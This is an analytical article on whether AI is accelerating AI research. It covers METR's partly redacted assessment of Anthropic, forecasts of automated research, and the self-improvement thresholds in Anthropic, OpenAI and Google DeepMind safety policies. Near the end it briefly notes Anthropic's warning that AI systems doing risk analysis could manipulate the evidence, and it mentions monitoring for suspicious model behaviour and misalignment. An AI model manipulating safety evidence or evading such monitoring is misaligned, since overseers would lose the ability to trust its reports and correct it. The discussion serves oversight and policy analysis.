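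METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore came from people working with AI, so it is evidence of uplift more than of automation.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks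 and forecasts.

Readers can partly follow the argument about the index, but they can't reconstruct the 80% figure. They also can't check METR's statement that it found no clear bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the details. That finding is one of the most important in the assessment, since all the growth models depend on how soon bottlenecks appear.

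The hidden evidence wasn't conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Publishing it all wouldn't have settled the question, but would have let other specialists debate the same data. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is consistent with METR's conclusion, since competitors would value a description of how the company sped up its research.

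### From a faster index to faster research

*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omits the qualifier "on well-specified tasks". The index is built from tests with checkable answers, and the newest models have done much worse on unscored research. A company could get better at training models for checkable tasks, and so raise its index faster, without a similar gain in research judgement. Chan and colleagues warned in March that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation.

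Tuning to benchmarks could have a similar effect. Companies train models on many practice tasks, which agents can now help write. If more of those tasks resemble the tests in the index, scores will rise faster than general ability. A constant amount of tuning would barely affect the comparison of slopes, because it would raise earlier and later scores alike. Only tuning that increased after October 2025 would make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR's tests of public models provide a partial check, and Kinniment and colleagues also found that abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly. But many of those tests also have checkable answers.

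More compute and staff are the other obvious explanation. Both were already growing before October 2025, so the earlier slope includes their effect. They can explain a steeper slope only if they started to grow faster or if the same growth began to have more effect. METR's finding about training compute also implies that, if training compute did not speed up, the rest of Anthropic's research must have sped up by more than the index. On dprkay's reading of the graph, the recent slope is about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier one at about 15. If growing training compute supplied 5 points a year in both periods, for example, everything else went from 10 points a year to 24, a 2.4-fold increase.

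However, training compute differs from experiment compute, to which Tadepalli attributes a good part of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic could afford more compute for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. OpenAI's records show that a research organisation can quickly put spare chips to use. When new security rules in August cut the chips assigned to experiments with its Astra models by 59%, other experiments took up about 85% of the freed chips within a week.

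This also weakens an inference in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson argues that Anthropic has already become about twice as fast through extra research labour without running short of compute, and that this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. The inference holds only if compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast over the same period. Davidson allows that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

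The most serious rival explanation is a new training method. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the slope of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. That was when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for the change, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

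METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But nostalgebraist also sees a roughly straight line after the change. If AI's share of the acceleration was smaller then and is 80% now, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. This could easily have happened with so few data points, but the simpler explanation doesn't require that coincidence.

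Davidson replies to such doubts that if extra AI labour didn't cause the acceleration, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, and these higher returns to research would also strengthen the feedback loop. His argument holds if the returns stay high, but a single productive method may raise them for a year or two and then run out. The next improvement could then be as hard to find as ever.

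Future models should help separate the explanations. If Claude's assistance is the main cause, better versions should help more, and the slope should keep getting steeper. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a one-time boost, the slope should stay near its new level or fall back. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might narrow the possibilities sooner, but so far only Anthropic and METR have seen them.

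## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Company records describe the present, so a date for full automation has to come from extrapolation or judgement. One of the best-known forecasts is old enough to check. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended 26 years ago without such a machine, though one miss doesn't refute a forecast of slightly better than even odds.

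In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Vinge kept the same dates in his 2010 talk *The Technological Singularity*. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away.

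### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

OpenAI set itself two deadlines in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI warned at the time that it might completely fail to meet these goals.

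On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. OpenAI also wrote the definition of the goal, which says an intern "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. In October, FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to make forecasts, gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfies a stricter milestone, which requires the system to be "autonomous". The doubt is reasonable, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's records needed human intervention, and tasks of a few days are longer still.

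Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the difference between the intern and the researcher in an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The researcher can work alone for longer and needs less specific instructions. The intern can try out a particular idea for improving a model, but Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if told only to make models more capable. The Decoder describes the 2028 researcher as a group of agents that can independently tackle complex problems in fields such as mathematics and physics. However, OpenAI's September announcement describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", so the company could meet its 2028 deadline and still need research staff.

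### Clark's 60%

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He bases the estimate mainly on public test results. On SWE-bench, the test of real software bugs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, it rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months.

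Clark concluded that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research because he thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. But he thought AI advanced mostly through routine work, as he and Favaro also argued in June, so he expected that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly. He also expected that within a year or two a model would train its successor from start to finish as a proof of concept, at least among models well below the frontier.

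Clark's argument about engineering is strong, but nearly all of his tests have answers that a program can check. They provide little evidence about whether AI systems can choose projects or recognise a failed approach, both of which agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. The forecast may also be hard to settle, because a system that "could plausibly" build its successor might exist without anyone letting it try. Clark's description to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* is easier to test. In that description, someone tells the system to make a better version of itself, and it does so completely autonomously.

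Anthropic has made an even bolder forecast, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers this unlikely but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

### AI 2027 and its milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, agents in the scenario improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and coding agents become good enough to matter for AI research in 2027. By the end of that year, AI has advanced from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

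The title *AI 2027* suggests a firmer prediction than its authors intended. Eli Lifland, one of them, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, it was faster than the authors' medians, though still close to the date most of them considered most likely. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely date when it has a long tail of later dates.

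The group, now called the AI Futures Project, forecasts three milestones:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

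The first two resemble Cotra's parity, so a company that had reached them might still work much faster with people than without them.

### How the model gets a date

The AI Futures Project's earlier model extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon seemed long enough for an automated coder. The group concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon is sufficient, or whether any finite horizon is. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last.

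Suppose a model can handle two-hour tasks, and an automated coder must handle tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can handle, must then double about ten times. If each doubling takes four months, this takes 40 months. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten doublings take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. The assumed shape of the curve therefore changes the date by more than a year, and the early data points aren't enough to tell which shape is right.

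The choice of threshold also depends on judgement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026, the group added a method that starts from the uplift of software engineers. It assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

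months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is the present uplift and U* is the uplift at which an automated coder exists. Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, U* at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The table shows the effect of changing one of these inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 | Mid-2028 |
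| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |

Most of the spread comes from not knowing how much AI helps today, which the productivity trials have not settled. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits it may have favoured values that fitted its existing views.

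### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times. In their December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, they had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026. For example, China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort.

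METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again in November. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from it, which was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Lifland had still thought that 2030 looked about right for a superhuman coder, which is an easier milestone.

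The new date comes from several calculations. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also took its August model, kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. This last result deserves little weight, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, the August model had given a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The remaining simulations were therefore unusual cases from a model that had just made a large error, and the group could not find out why it had.

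The revised date is also too early if much of the acceleration came from a one-time gain in training methods, as nostalgebraist suspects. METR's findings are a good reason to forecast an earlier date than before, but they are weak evidence for any particular year.

### What AI researchers expected

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) summarises a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that machines would be able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, though individual answers ranged from years to centuries. That date came from a broader question about human-level machine intelligence, and other wordings produced different dates. The respondents agreed more closely that AI research was among the hardest occupations to automate fully.

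Owen interviewed eight researchers about what they expected over the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four had expectations in between. All eight thought AI would mainly automate coding and debugging, while people would still form hypotheses and interpret results.

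After two years, the optimists' predictions about engineering had come true, sooner than they expected. The shared prediction about hypotheses and interpretation has held up better, although the newest models now design some experiments well when their results can be scored quickly.

Full automation could still take decades if agents take over nearly all the engineering but a few kinds of judgement improve slowly because feedback on them is scarce. Even at the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance in August that the automated coder would arrive after January 2035. Opinion can also change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls finishing an explanation of why forecasts were getting longer just as new developments made it out of date.

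### Why the dates differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the milestones are side by side.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast or target | People's remaining role in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Possibly large |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Supervision |
| Clark | System that could build its successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | None needed |
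| FutureSearch | Google DeepMind reports reaching a warning level for AI research | About 31% by the end of 2027 | Depends on the level |
| 2023 survey, in Owen | Machines able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks | At least even odds by 2044, for over half of respondents | None needed |

The forecasts also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause in 2027 would not prove its date wrong. FutureSearch has to allow for the possibility that a company reaches a warning level late or doesn't report reaching it.

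The early forecasts mostly extrapolate trends on well-specified tasks. One of the November extrapolations tracks "research taste", and the group's August estimates were influenced by preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But those results also came from tasks with checkable answers. When Baig and colleagues asked Opus 5 to choose between research proposals, it did little better than guessing. Extrapolating from the preliminary results gives a date in 2027, but there is no trend to extrapolate from the result on proposals.

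Views about bottlenecks account for much of the rest. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data could delay the automated coder a little. Halstead suspects that agents' poor reasoning about evidence, or their failure to do what people intend, could hold back uplift even as their technical skill grows. In August, the group also added to its model the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

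### Who makes the forecasts

The commercial interests of OpenAI and Anthropic affect their forecasts as well as the records they publish. Anthropic published a research agenda in the same week as Clark's forecast, and Axios called the agenda a "positioning play" because the company has built its brand on being responsible about AI risk. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and the AI Futures Project publishes its mistakes and has moved its dates in both directions. The interests are a better reason to discount OpenAI's verdict on its own intern than to discount the forecasts, because OpenAI also controlled the definition and the data for that verdict.

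Selection bias is harder to correct for. People who think automated research is decades away have less reason to join an AI company or spend years forecasting it. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to the views of company researchers who expect automation even sooner than the project does, but acknowledges that many others expect it later.

The forecasts also share evidence. FutureSearch supplied five of the forecasts in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's staff surveys influenced the AI Futures Project's estimates of uplift, and similar surveys contributed to the METR assessment behind its November revision. When these groups agree, it may be partly because they used some of the same evidence. Clark's estimate is somewhat more independent because he worked mostly from public papers and products, although he also used Anthropic's own optimisation test.

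## The threshold in company safety rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety policy that calls for extra precautions once AI's role in AI research reaches a specified threshold. Each company wrote its own policy and decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

### Where each company draws the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in two ways. The first is replacement, where its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of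 models. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

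In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be to triple algorithmic progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then settles on roughly ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it is a quarter of the fortyfold gain implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said AI made them about 12 times faster on average. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

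OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge this by either of two signs: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a model that, for several months, cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

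Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for acceleration and automation. In the September 2025 edition, the acceleration level applies once people have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The automation level applies once AI can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

| Level | What it measures | How much | What follows |
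|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Replacement of researchers | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Security projects, full logging, alignment tests, outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Speed of progress | Twice the pace without much help from AI | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | One very good engineer for each researcher | No release until safeguards are good enough |
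| OpenAI, Critical | Replacement or speed | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of progress | Substantially faster than in the past | Measures against theft and misuse |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Replacement of researchers | Any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost | Measures against theft and misuse |

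Anthropic's test of speed is easier to meet than OpenAI's, but meeting it has milder consequences, none of which requires Anthropic to stop training models. Anthropic plans to log all important AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

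OpenAI's Critical level does require a halt, but the speed test might detect the problem late. The framework's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation every four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace was lasting, it could build about three more generations. The test for a superhuman research agent could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion to distinguish such an agent from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. The framework also never defines safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so outsiders can't predict when OpenAI would let work resume.

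### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the responsible scaling officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 revision, similarly calls the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

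At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has reached the threshold also have a commercial interest in continuing. An outside reviewer can show whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR has done twice for Anthropic, but can't remove the conflict of interest.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's earlier policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

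The new threshold required AI to compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating. This is sensible, but the speed test can miss a company that has come to depend almost entirely on AI while other sources of progress decline. The separate replacement test would have to catch that case.

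In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that was small, offered coarse answer options and asked for judgements that people often get wrong, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

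METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are better evidence because a company might not announce that it had automated its research. METR also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which would reveal a change before it was complete.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered the period up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still judged it had not reached the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high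 than too low. But in the same version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure was above two.

Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, while METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it made a very uncertain estimate look clearly lower than two. In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, even though they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

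In early November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have met the threshold already. Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company now considered the threshold met. Anthropic based this decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on the observed effects of the models it already had.

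A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the system card judges only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes into account the progress Anthropic expects to make. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this, and counting expected progress is a strength, because a rule that required proof would apply too late.

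The distinction may still have practical consequences. The policy defines "highly capable" models as those that cross the automated-research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is not one of these models, so it isn't clear whether the declaration already requires such a review.

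Google DeepMind, by contrast, stated that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither of the company's levels. Under the September 2025 wording, the acceleration level requires that AI has already sped up progress, so two companies with the same evidence and expectations could reach opposite conclusions. Google DeepMind's statement therefore doesn't show that its research has sped up less than Anthropic's.

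OpenAI's term "research intern" has a similar wording problem. The company's High level refers to a mid-career engineer, but it measures how much help each researcher gets in total. Many interns working at once might provide as much help as one good engineer, even though an intern sounds less useful. OpenAI's figures for agent running time aren't enough to show whether they would.

### A single line through a gradual process

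Anthropic writes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". AI's share of the research grows a little with each model, and estimates of its effect are much too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 times the old pace from twice the old pace. The result also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, its later pace looks like a larger speedup, so the policy uses the fastest sustained pace as the baseline. But that pace also has to come from a period when AI contributed little, and such a period gets harder to identify as AI takes on more of the work.

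Reporting delays add to the problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If progress doubles in speed, the interval between reports contains what used to be six to twelve months of progress. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap of up to a month between a report's cut-off date and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

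Several thresholds would fit a gradual process better than one. Companies could start with more frequent measurements and outside review, require stronger security later, and reserve a halt for nearly full automation. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible. Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels in April 2026, but the tracked level listed alongside its machine-learning research levels concerns stealth and situational awareness, not the pace of research.

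One advantage of a single threshold is that the company has to say publicly whether the threshold has been met. Without one, Anthropic could have described its research as somewhat faster each quarter and never committed itself. Because Anthropic had published a definition, METR could compare the company's private figures with it, and Anthropic had to tell potential investors when its judgement changed. The threshold has been more useful for making the company disclose what it knows than for controlling what it does next.

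Automation also makes these judgements harder to check. Anthropic's policy warns that, beyond the threshold, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence, so it recommends much higher standards of proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already included Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a review might find errors, but it isn't independent evidence that Claude is safe.

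### Whether anyone will slow down

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, according to *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* in Tom's Hardware. Fortune described this as urging an industry-wide pause, which is a stronger demand. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down.

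Anthropic has not promised to do so alone. The introduction to its policy explains that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development of highly capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and delay as long as it needs to, unless it loses its lead.
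- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. A race would be most dangerous in that situation. Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

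Anthropic's prospectus makes a voluntary pause look less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to "close the loop" (recursive self-improvement) and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. He says Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but the rest of its plan for slowing down depends on action by the whole industry.

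OpenAI's conditions depend less on its competitors. Its framework rules out releasing a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. These rules are stricter as written, but OpenAI itself judges when a model has reached a level and when the safeguards are good enough.

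Some critics think a company that wants a slowdown could begin with its own research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that if such a company is a leading laboratory, it should not use its best model for frontier research. This would directly weaken the feedback loop, and the company could still sell the model and use it for safety work. Such restrictions are technically possible, since Anthropic already limited what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, which prevented Kirgis and colleagues from testing it.

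Anthropic's argument about careless competitors is a serious reply, because the company could lose its lead if it gave up its best research tool. The argument's strength depends on how quickly rivals would catch up and how much a safety-minded leader can influence them, and no one has measured either. Howard's proposal also wouldn't require Anthropic to give up AI assistance altogether. Its researchers could use an older model, and the loss of speed would be good evidence of how much the newest one contributes.

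Outsiders can't judge these arguments well while the most informative evidence stays secret. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then examine the full assessment without revealing it to competitors, though they would learn much less about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
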